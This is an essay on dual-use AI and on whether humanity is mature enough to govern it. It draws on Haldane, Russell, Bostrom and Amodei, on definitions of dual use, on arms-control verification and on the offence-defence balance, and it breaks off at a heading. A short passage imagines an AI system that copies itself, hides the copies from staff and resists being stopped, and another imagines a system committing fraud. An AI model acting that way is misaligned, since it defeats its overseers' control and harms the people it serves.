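# Dual-use AI and whether humanity is mature enough to govern it

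## The worry that power has grown faster than wisdom

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write, plan, program and prove theorems, and many of these abilities are both useful and dangerous. Skill at finding flaws in software, for example, helps both the engineers who fix them and the thieves who exploit them. Since the 1920s, scientists, philosophers and theologians have discussed a broader worry that human power over nature grows fast, while the judgement and self-control needed to use it well grow slowly or not at all. If that is right, societies would be unfit to govern an AI powerful enough to remake the world, and some people conclude that humanity should wait before building one.

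Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave the term roughly this sense in 2016. The definition depends only on consequences, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend, or what is right. What people intend can be very different from what is right. A system that carries out a tyrant's orders exactly matches its user's intentions and does terrible things. So even if engineers learn to make AI do exactly what people tell it, the results will still depend on what people tell it to do.

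As of early October 2026, AI does some work at an expert's level but still needs people for much else. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7 per cent on a test that humans solve completely. The best model scored about half of one per cent when the test came out in March. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) says the same model is OpenAI's first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and warned that some could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026). However, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people still had to step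 in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

### Haldane and Russell

The worry took its modern form in an exchange between two Cambridge men. J. B. S. Haldane, a biochemist who had fought in the First World War, gave a lecture in February 1923 that he published as *Daedalus or Science and the Future* (1924). He opened with the case against science. He remembered a battle in 1915 in which the masses of shell smoke looked like the real combatants and the men like their servants. He also recalled guests at a dance in India staring at a new star, and wondered whether somebody there had caused it with a too successful experiment in radioactivity. Near the end he summed up the objection by saying that man armed with science "is like a baby with a box of matches".

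Haldane thought humanity would learn from the harm its new powers caused, though he didn't claim it was already mature enough to handle them. For centuries idealists had urged people to give up war and unite the world under one government, without success. Then chemists and engineers made war so ruinous that governments set up the League of Nations. He thought applied science magnifies an injustice until ordinary people can't bear it and put an end to it, so he welcomed any development that forces them to choose between moral progress and destruction. He also saw that the moral value of a trait depends on how much power people have. Patriotism is more dangerous among people with strong weapons than among people with weak ones, so a society can become less fit to govern itself without anyone in it becoming a worse person.

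The League did not prevent the Second World War. Haldane had allowed for that, writing that it might take "another world-war or two" to convert the majority. He also thought the next war might wreck the chance of organising the planet, in which case mankind would wait a couple of thousand years for another try, a period he called negligible to a student of geology. His argument is weakest here, because it depends on humanity surviving its mistakes long enough to learn from them, and he gave little reason to expect that it would.

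The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924) that science lets the holders of power carry out their purposes more fully. Everyone gains if those purposes are good, but Russell judged those of his own day to be mainly evil. He blamed instincts that no longer suited their setting. A wolf needs a fierce hunger because food is hard to get, but the dog, its descendant, overeats when food is plentiful. Russell thought human rivalry was like that hunger, and that industrial society gave it unlimited opportunities. The telegraph, the railway and the mass press let a few people at the centre direct millions, but this organisation mostly stopped at national borders because the people who ran big business wanted to beat a rival more than they wanted money. Russell pointed out that no one suggests two football teams should take turns scoring, even though they would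 score far more goals that way.

Russell's most useful passage on the question of waiting is about self-knowledge. He imagined that physiologists had learned to make people kind by injection. They could kidnap the world's rulers and inject them, but they would have to inject themselves first. Otherwise they would accept titles and money to inject ferocity into recruits. Rulers would use the same science to produce obedience at home. Russell therefore thought that a science of human nature would give more power to the people already in charge, and that humanity could understand itself very well and still behave badly. He saw one solid hope, a world government imposed by force by a single group (he suggested the United States), and in his last sentence he wondered whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

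Russell's judgment that the purposes of the powerful are "in the main evil" rests on little more than the recent war and his low opinion of statesmen, and he admits that medicine had done real good. A reader can reject this judgment and still accept the structure of his argument. The effects of a new capability depend on the aims of whoever controls it, and making the capability stronger does not improve those aims.

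### Imagination and training

The Austrian philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) thought that even people with decent aims would fail. In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956) he described what his readers now call the Promethean gap, after the Titan who stole fire for mankind. Fuchs's *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* describes it as the gap between what people can produce with technology and what they can imagine of its effects. "We are unable to conceive what we can construct", Anders wrote in 1957. The atomic bomb was the extreme case, because a bomber crew can destroy a city in a minute and nobody on board can picture the deaths.

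Anders's *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957) concludes that nobody may claim the decision about the bomb as a matter for specialists, because the experts and rulers who control it can't imagine it any better than anyone else. Its remedy is for people to widen their "moral fantasy", meaning moral imagination, until they can grasp what they are doing and then accept or reject it. Anders later treated the computer as another case, remarking in 1980 that people build machines that produce more data in a second than a thousand men could use in a thousand hours, as Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* recounts. Against the Current (2026) links the present revival of interest in him partly to AI and automation, and a recent English translation of his 1956 book has made his work more accessible.

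Anders may ask too much of imagination. An airline maintenance rule works even though no manager can picture every crash it prevents. Institutions let people act well even when they can't feel what is at stake. But people have to see a number of crashes before they can write such a rule, and Anders was thinking of events that happen only once.

Romano Guardini, an Italian-born German priest and philosopher, attributed the problem to a lack of training. In the encyclical *Laudato si'* (2015), Pope Francis quotes Guardini's claim in *The End of the Modern World* (1950) that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well". Francis explains that responsibility, values and conscience have not kept pace with the enormous development of technology. He also criticizes the assumption that any increase in power is progress, because it hides the problem. This diagnosis is more hopeful than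 Russell's, since people can acquire training more easily than they can change their instincts. A society could in principle teach restraint as it teaches medicine, but neither Guardini nor Francis shows that such teaching would work fast enough to keep up with the growth of power.

The Vatican has since applied this argument to AI. *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), a note from two of its departments, ends by distinguishing wisdom from a mass of accessible knowledge. Pope Leo XIV went further in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he signed on 15 May 2026 and released ten days later. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports that he compares the AI race to a new Tower of Babel that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he pleads for guardrails and for limits on technology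 companies' power over the computing resources AI depends on. This shifts the emphasis from Guardini's untrained modern man to a few firms. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of one of these firms, the AI developer Anthropic, attended the encyclical's presentation.

### Adolescents and children

In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that a species which gathers power without wisdom will surely destroy itself. He called the present stage a "technological adolescence", a dangerous period that a civilisation may not survive, and he thought about it partly through the search for extraterrestrial life. The number of civilisations in the galaxy at any moment is the rate at which they arise multiplied by how long they last. If one arises every ten years and each destroys itself within a century, there are at most ten at a time, but if each lasts ten million years, there are a million.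 A single radio signal from another civilisation would therefore be good news, because it would suggest that at least one had survived this stage.

The metaphor of humanity as a teenager is perhaps too comforting. Most teenagers grow up, because their bodies mature on schedule and adults keep them alive in the meantime, but nothing similar guarantees that a civilisation will mature.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, removed the comfort. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he compared humanity before the arrival of such machines to "small children playing with a bomb". A sensible child would put the thing down and fetch a grown-up. But there are many children in the room, each can set the bomb off, and there is no grown-up. Bostrom's addition is that the average level of wisdom may not matter much, since the least careful party decides for everyone. If twenty groups could each build a dangerous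 system, and each has a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all twenty hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 36 per cent. (This assumes that they decide independently. In reality they watch one another, which could make restraint spread or make it collapse.)

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, at about one in six. He put the risk from AI that is not aligned with human values at about one in ten, and the risk from all natural causes together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at only about one in ten thousand. These are one careful person's judgements rather than measurements, but if they are roughly right, nearly all of the danger comes from what people make. Ord also uses Sagan's metaphor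 to work out humanity's age. A typical species lasts about a million years and humanity is about 200,000 years old, which makes it sixteen on the scale of an eighty-year life. He wants humanity to become wiser without giving up technology, though he does propose a "long reflection" before it makes choices it can't undo.

### Three claims that travel together

People who quote these authors tend to treat three claims as one. The dual-use claim is that AI can do great good and great harm, often through the same capability. The immaturity claim is that the societies about to receive AI lack the foresight, agreement and self-restraint to govern it. The waiting claim is that humanity should therefore hold off until it is fit to govern AI.

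Even if a technology is dual-use and humanity is too immature to govern it, waiting is justified only if humanity is able to wait, would grow wiser in the meantime, and would suffer less harm from the delay than from the danger it avoids. For some technologies, all of this is plausible. Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned in 1994 against hurrying to build machines that could push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth, because the same machines could push a harmless asteroid onto one. Large impacts are so rare that going a few decades without protection adds very little risk. Waiting is harder to justify for AI that might cure diseases, because people die of those diseases every day.

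Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts that AI is dual-use and mostly agrees that humanity is too immature to govern it, but he rejects waiting. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which borrows its title from Sagan, is about "powerful AI", by which he means systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought they could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He expects them to bring enormous advances in biology and economic growth, but fears they could also escape control, help terrorists kill millions, help a dictator or a company seize power, and put vast numbers of people out of work. He finds it "deeply unclear" whether human institutions are mature enough to handle them.

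Amodei also explains why governing AI maturely would be difficult even for people who tried, since reducing one danger can increase another. Building slowly and carefully could let authoritarian states get ahead, the tools that defend democracies against those states could be turned on their own citizens, and a panicked response to AI-assisted terrorism could end in a surveillance state. So restraint alone would not be enough, and a society would have to judge how much of each danger to accept.

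Yet he calls the idea of stopping, or even substantially slowing, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for AI is simple, so if one company holds back, others will get there nearly as fast, and if all the democracies hold back, authoritarian states will carry on, with no means of enforcement to stop them. He instead proposes a small delay, in which the democracies deny those states advanced chips and use the lead they gain to build more carefully. Oddly, this reasoning relies heavily on the same immaturity that makes waiting attractive. He says AI is such a "glittering prize" that civilisation can hardly impose any restraint on it.

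Haldane had said much the same in 1923. He argued that capitalism would protect scientists because their work was profitable, and that competing nations would never give up the advantages of research. He granted that a sufficiently universal protest could still stop research.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is much more worried about AI than Amodei, objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's essay in effect affirms a commitment to racing and rules out doing very much about the danger. The objection has some merit. When the head of a leading AI company predicts that nobody will stop, he is partly telling the world what his own company will do, and other companies will plan accordingly. He may still be right about authoritarian states, whose conduct Anthropic does not control, but his prediction is weaker evidence than the same prediction from someone outside the race. By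 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei was himself asking the industry to coordinate on its speed.

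## What "dual use" means and how AI fits it

Few people dispute that AI is dual-use, but customs officials, bioethicists and the drafters of presidential orders have used the term to mean different things. A society that wanted to restrict dual-use AI would first have to define which AI the term covers.

### Four definitions

The phrase "dual use" comes from arms control. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* traces the exact term to a 1993 passage about products that have ordinary uses and also go into weapons of mass destruction. Its writer assumed that readers already knew the idea. Export law still uses this sense. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) controls the export of dual-use items, which "can be used for both civil and military purposes", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on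 dual-use enters into force*. These include software, technology and anything that can help someone design, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In practice, officials work from a list with technical thresholds, so a pump is controlled only if it meets the listed specifications.

Under this definition, a customs officer does not have to judge whether a use is good or evil. But a military use can be good, such as shooting down a missile aimed at a city, and a police force that reads dissidents' messages can do terrible harm even though it is formally a civil body. The same EU regulation already goes beyond its own definition by restricting exports of cyber-surveillance tools that a buyer might use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights.

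A moral definition of dual use came from biology. *Dual-use decision making* recounts that in 2001 Australian scientists studying mousepox engineered a strain that killed vaccinated mice. The work might have helped to control rodent plagues, but mousepox is a relative of smallpox. Later that year somebody mailed anthrax to American senators and media figures, infecting twenty-two people and killing five. In 2007 the philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid defined the "dual-use dilemma" without mentioning armies. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes their explanation that the dilemma arises because one piece of research can have "the potential to be used for bad as well as good purposes". The researcher faces the dilemma, but somebody else does the harm, such as a person who steals a dangerous organism.

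Miller and Selgelid's definition covers crime, terrorism and repression. Its weakness is that it excludes almost nothing, since a determined person can do harm with most knowledge, so others have set a threshold. A 2004 report from the US National Research Council, summarised in *One Study, Two Paths*, limited the term to research that people could misapply to cause substantial damage to health, agriculture, the environment, the economy or national security. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) requires a risk of bad use high enough to make it unclear whether the scientist may go ahead at all.

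John Forge, a philosopher of science, proposed in 2010 that the threshold be tied to weapons. On his definition, an item is dual-use if there is a high enough risk that people will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that they will use it in an improvised one, provided that weapons are not its main purpose. An item can be knowledge, a technology or an artefact, and he counts natural things such as anthrax spores as artefacts once somebody has prepared them for a purpose. The definition depends on whether actual people have the means and the will to do harm, so the same substance could be dual-use in one decade and not in the next. But it leaves out harm done without a weapon, so it would not cover the harm done by a system for spying on a whole population, which isn't a weapon in any usual sense.

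The one definition written for AI comes from *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which US President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that was trained on broad data, worked in a wide range of contexts and had at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse, which was sensible because people find ways around safeguards.

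The size requirement was the part of the order most likely to become outdated, because although parameters are easy to count, engineers keep getting more ability out of smaller models. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His own order of June 2026 uses the term "covered frontier model", and officials will identify such models through a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order did not define the term and gave agencies until 1 August to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

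The moral sense of "dual use", with a threshold for harm, is the most useful one for asking whether humanity is mature enough to govern AI. In this sense, a dual-use technology is one that people make or want for good purposes and can also use to cause serious harm. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* notes that writing on the subject has been moving from "civil or military" towards "beneficial or harmful". This definition requires somebody to decide what is harmful and how much harm is serious.

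### Hard cases

A kitchen knife can kill, and soldiers carry knives, so it meets both the export definition and Miller and Selgelid's if they are read literally. But nobody would require a license for one, because a person with a knife can hurt only a few others, and police and hospitals already know how to respond. So whether a technology deserves the dual-use label depends partly on how well society copes with the harm it can do.

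Ammonium nitrate, an example in *Ethical prompting*, is a fertiliser that can also explode. In 1995 an American extremist killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made largely from it. Forge's clause about improvised weapons covers this case. Some governments now restrict who may buy ammonium nitrate, but farmers still use it.

A uranium centrifuge is the textbook case because it can enrich both fuel for a power station and material for a bomb. All the definitions cover it except the American one, which applies only to AI. People disagree about which of its uses are bad. A French general may believe that his country's warheads keep the peace, and a campaigner against nuclear energy may dislike the power station as well. An export official can ignore that disagreement, but anyone using Miller and Selgelid's definition has to decide which uses are bad.

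The export definition poorly fits a program that finds flaws in software, because a gang that uses one to shut down a hospital for ransom is not a military user. How much such programs help attackers and defenders has to be measured. Forge's definition covers the program if malicious code counts as a weapon. Biden's order explicitly named this danger, but only for very large general models, so it would not have covered a small specialised program.

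A persuasive chatbot might help one person quit smoking and trick another into giving away her savings. Forge's definition excludes it unless propaganda counts as a weapon. The American order's examples did not include persuasion, though the list was open-ended. Miller and Selgelid's definition easily covers it. Even then, it can be hard to say which use is bad. If a chatbot helps a party win an election, the party's voters may call it good campaigning, and everyone else may call it manipulation.

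Alignment research is the most awkward case, because its purpose is safety but its methods work for whoever gives the instructions. Armies want obedient systems too. According to the Congressional Research Service, a memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026 requires the AI systems that US national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A researcher who thinks uncontrolled AI is far more dangerous than obedient AI will have no doubt that she may continue her work. If she is right, she doesn't have a dual-use problem in Douglas's sense, although she still has one in Miller and Selgelid's. That seems a fair description of her position, since her work could help a tyrant and she may still be right to do it.

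People who spend their careers on a helpful technology can overlook its harmful uses. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described an experiment at a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to a conference on how new technologies might affect chemical and biological weapons, so the staff decided to test how their own software could be misused. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known nerve agents. The staff made none of them and withheld the details. They admitted that they had never considered misuse before.

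The study's predictions would be hard to turn into a weapon. Nobody tested the new molecules in a laboratory, and making a nerve agent takes skill, equipment and ingredients that governments monitor. The study is better evidence that competent researchers with decent aims can fail to foresee misuse, since these researchers didn't consider how their work could be misused until a conference invitation prompted them to.

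### When nobody chooses the harm

Misuse is harm that a person chooses to do with a technology. *Responsibilities or Requirements* (Husbands, 2014) describes dual-use research as work for beneficial purposes that others might misuse to cause deliberate harm. But much harm is not deliberate. In August 2020, ammonium nitrate that had been stored for years in the port of Beirut exploded by accident and killed more than two hundred people. The Oklahoma City bomber had used the same substance. The two cases needed different safeguards, because checks on buyers would not have prevented the Beirut explosion and safer warehouses would not have stopped the bomber.

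AI adds the possibility that the system itself acts against its users' wishes. Suppose a company has an AI system run its computer network, and the system copies itself elsewhere and hides the copies from the staff. No person chose that, but it isn't quite an ordinary accident, because the system may keep working towards the result after people try to stop it. Biden's order listed evasion of human control alongside biological weapons. NTIA, the US agency that reported on such models while the order was in force, called this risk "as-yet speculative".

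A single list is convenient for a regulator, but the risks on it need different remedies, and those remedies can conflict. Better alignment makes a system less likely to escape its users' control, but it also makes the system a more dependable tool for a user who wants to commit murder. Good character isn't a complete remedy either, since a society of entirely good people could still lose control of a system they didn't understand. Some cases are mixed, as when a manager tells a system to raise profits by any means and it commits fraud. The manager didn't choose the fraud, but he deliberately avoided finding out how the system was raising profits.

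Dual use is also different from generality. Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads through much of the economy while it improves and gets cheaper, as the steam engine and the computer did. Uranium enrichment is dual-use but has few purposes. AI is both dual-use and general-purpose, which is why it is so hard to control by treaty.

### Why arms control struggles with AI

Almost every technology has some military use and some civilian use, so the label "dual use" alone predicts very little. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) replaces it with two properties that come in degrees. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship has, but an attack drone can look just like a drone for sale in a shop. The two uses are also easier to tell apart if the military and civilian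 versions come from different factories, are kept in different places, or take a long time to convert from one to the other. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Nuclear technology has a few important uses in isolated places, while aircraft have many uses everywhere.

These properties matter because an arms treaty has to let each side detect cheating without exposing either side's other secrets. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need to see more. If the technology is widely used, what they see reveals more about the rest of the country's forces and industry. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both problems a "dead zone" for arms control.

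They tested this on twenty-four weapons technologies. Five fell in the dead zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had major verification problems. By contrast, states let inspectors into uranium enrichment plants. An outsider can't easily tell whether a plant is for fuel or for bombs, but a centrifuge hall reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

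AI does badly on both counts. The software that plans a supermarket's deliveries could plan an army's supplies, and the building would look the same from outside. Inspectors would need to examine the system itself to tell the uses apart, and the same system might be running in banks, hospitals and air defence. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

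That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They excluded from their test any technology that merely improves other weapons, such as electricity, partly because states gain little from limiting such technologies and so rarely try. Yet they describe AI as this kind of enabling technology, so their verdict on AI extends the theory to a kind of case they didn't test. They also did their own grading of the technologies, and a dead zone with five members, including the motor vehicle, is a small sample. Their reasoning about inspections is still persuasive, and it doesn't depend on the number of cases.

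Distinguishability can also change. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and a proposed missile freeze failed largely over inspections. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were not, and agreement became much easier. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe hope that states could deliberately make military AI distinguishable too. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military AI to run on distinct hardware or carry technical markers. But a state that wants to hide a military system has an incentive to leave the marker off, so the scheme still needs a way to find unmarked systems.

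The computers may be easier to monitor than the software. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) points out that training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips in a building that uses a great deal of power, which is hard to hide. However, the same building may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, and an inspector who checks the size of a training run may also learn how fast the country could mobilise its computing power. Harack is more hopeful. His *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes ways to check AI agreements that he considers workable, and his *AI Verification* (2026) argues that new tools could do this without making states or firms expose their secrets. Even if he is right, inspectors who confirmed that a training run kept to the rules would not know whether a hospital or an air force will use the finished model.

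Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate how people use AI than who may have it. They admit that under such rules a state can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a small cyberattack, but it would be a poor approach to anything that could end a civilisation.

The same difficulty appears on a smaller scale when a company that sells access to an AI model gets a question about a flaw in a bank's software. The company can't easily tell whether the question came from the bank's engineer or a thief. It could find out more by reading its customers' conversations and checking who they are, but honest customers would then lose their privacy.

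### Whether the technology itself is neutral

Discussions of dual use often include the idea that technology is neutral and only its users are good or bad. The popular version is the American gun owners' slogan that guns don't kill people. Douglas describes a scientist's version, which he calls "scientific isolationism". This is roughly the view that scientists may decide what to research without judging how others are likely to use the results. Russell also came close to treating technology as neutral when he blamed the purposes of the powerful.

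The political theorist Langdon Winner attacked this view in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His famous example was some low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who planned much of modern New York, had supposedly built them too low for buses to pass under, which kept poor and Black people away from his beaches. If so, the bridges went on excluding people long after Moses had gone, whatever the drivers beneath them intended. Winner also argued more broadly that some technologies require a particular kind of politics, or at least fit it much better than any other. He thought an atomic bomb requires a strict and secretive chain of command, so a country that has one must be authoritarian in at least that part of its government.

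Historians have cast doubt on the bridge story. The sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that buses were already banned from the parkways, so the height of the bridges didn't keep out anyone the law allowed in. In 2014 the philosopher Joseph Pitt objected to the whole idea that objects have values. He said he could find bricks and stones in an overpass, but no values. He thought values belong to the people who design and use things, so in his view Winner had shown at most that Moses was a bigot.

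Pitt is right that a bridge has no aims of its own, but Winner's argument doesn't depend on its having any. A technology can affect what people do by making some actions easier and others harder. A gun in a drawer, for example, makes a quarrel more likely to end in a death. Once anyone can download an AI model, nobody can take it back, and it helps lone criminals as well as lone inventors. If the same model runs only on its maker's computers, the maker can cut off criminals, but it also gains power over everyone who depends on the model. People can use either version well or badly, but the likely harms differ.

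If technology were strictly neutral, only better users could solve the problem of dual use, and waiting for humanity to mature would seem the natural course. If design also matters, a society that is not yet wise can still build versions of a technology that are harder to abuse. But the people who choose the design belong to the same society, and they may prefer the version that gives them the most control.

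## Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

A technology can be dual-use and still do far more good than harm. Cars kill more than a million people a year and robbers use them to escape, yet almost nobody wants to ban them. Whether AI is dangerous on balance depends on how much it helps attackers compared with defenders, how many people can use it, and whether anyone can repair the damage. A company with a backup can restore files it loses to criminals, but deaths from a pandemic are irreversible.

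The offence-defence balance is how much a capability helps people cause harm compared with how much it helps them prevent or repair it. The term comes from the study of war, and scholars have used it to mean several things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists, among others, the temptation to attack, the difficulty of attacking and the extent of the damage. These can move in different directions. If all banks buy the same security software, they may suffer fewer break-ins, but a single break-in could affect them all. The paper concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it towards defence in any case. That is good advice for an engineer, but a society deciding whether to wait needs at least a rough idea of how bad the danger is, so that it can compare the danger with what it would lose by waiting.

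### When more investment helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Some older definitions treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so an attacker who needed $3 million to beat a $1 million defense would need $6 million to beat a $2 million one. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that the ratio can change. A wall along half a border is of little use because an army can walk round it, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border in 1940, probably in part because of the cost, and the Germans went round it.

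Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has N flaws, an attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and repairs D, with both searching at random. On average, the attacker is left with A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. If there are a hundred flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker is left with about nine, because the defender has probably found only one of the same ten. If each side finds fifty, the attacker is left with about twenty-five. But if each finds ninety, that number falls back to about nine, and if both find all hundred, it falls to zero. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in the line that larger ones can fill.

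AI tools that search for flaws have the same effect as both sides investing more, so in this model they help attackers at first and defenders later. The shift toward defenders may come sooner if the tools lead both sides to the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect ambiguous, but thought defenders would clearly win if they could find most of the flaws in their software faster than programmers added new ones.

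This hopeful result depends on defenders making the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that many companies may not invest in defence at all. In the example above, if an attacker finds ninety flaws and the defender finds only ten, the attacker can use about eighty-one of them. Even when a flaw is found and repaired, a small hospital with old computers gets no protection if it never installs the repair.

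The result also requires that a defender can hold any point he fully covers, and has enough resources to cover them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought missile defence unlikely to meet these conditions, and they left attacks with pathogens for later work. Biology looks harder to defend than software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is thin support, but a plausible reason for the claim is that people can't fix weaknesses in the human immune system as quickly as they can fix software. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020)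 recounts the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders, partly because programmers who learn of a flaw can change the code.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom argues that humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet because it has been lucky, and that it can't put a ball back after drawing it.

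He illustrates this with nuclear weapons. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have the bomb. But suppose anybody could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. If the physicist who discovered this kept quiet, somebody else would soon discover it, and no government could remove all the glass and metal from the world. Physicists in the 1930s could not choose how hard a bomb would be to make.

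Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop a small group from committing a terrible crime. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, so many act out of self-interest and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

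The easy atomic bomb is an example of Type-1 vulnerability, one of several kinds Bostrom distinguishes, in which a technology lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. The more destructive the technology is, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, civilisation might well survive, but if the same team could release a disease that killed billions, it probably wouldn't last more than a few years.

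In Type-2a, powerful actors have strong reasons to do the damage. If missile submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, each superpower might have struck first for fear that the other would. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that could create such incentives. In Type-2b, many people each do a little harm that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. Type-0 is a hidden danger that even cautious and cooperative people overlook. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

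Whether greater maturity would help depends on which of these dangers a society faces. If a handful of governments hold the weapons, trusting one another as Finland and Sweden do would help a great deal. Bostrom thinks improving people's character would do surprisingly little against Type-1 dangers. He estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to do so with a new technology. It might take thousands, in which case halving their number could help, or it might take only one.

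### The arithmetic of access

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, and that no threat of punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is more than eight thousand people. Nearly all of them lack the means, so the risk from a technology depends heavily on how many people it would equip to do it.

Suppose N actors are each able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a chance p of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten actors at 1 in 10,000 each, this comes to about 0.1 per cent. With a million actors at 1 in a million each, it comes to about 63 per cent, which is over six hundred times higher even though each actor is a hundred times less dangerous. To bring the risk back down to 0.1 per cent, each of the million would have to become about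 a thousand times safer still, and it is hard to imagine a moral education that would achieve this.

The formula again assumes that people decide independently, but one attack may inspire imitators or frighten governments into preventing the next. They also share the same technology, which might not work. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it works for nobody, but that if it does work, each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it to cause a catastrophe. The average chance per person is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. If the technology works, though, about ten people would be expected to use it this way within the year.

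Nobody has measured p, so the formula can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is, but it does give a reason to worry about how easily AI spreads. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, while an AI model spreads cheaply once somebody releases its weights, or parameters. The formula should count only those able to cause a catastrophe with a model, who could be far fewer than those who have a copy.

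### Surveillance and its critics

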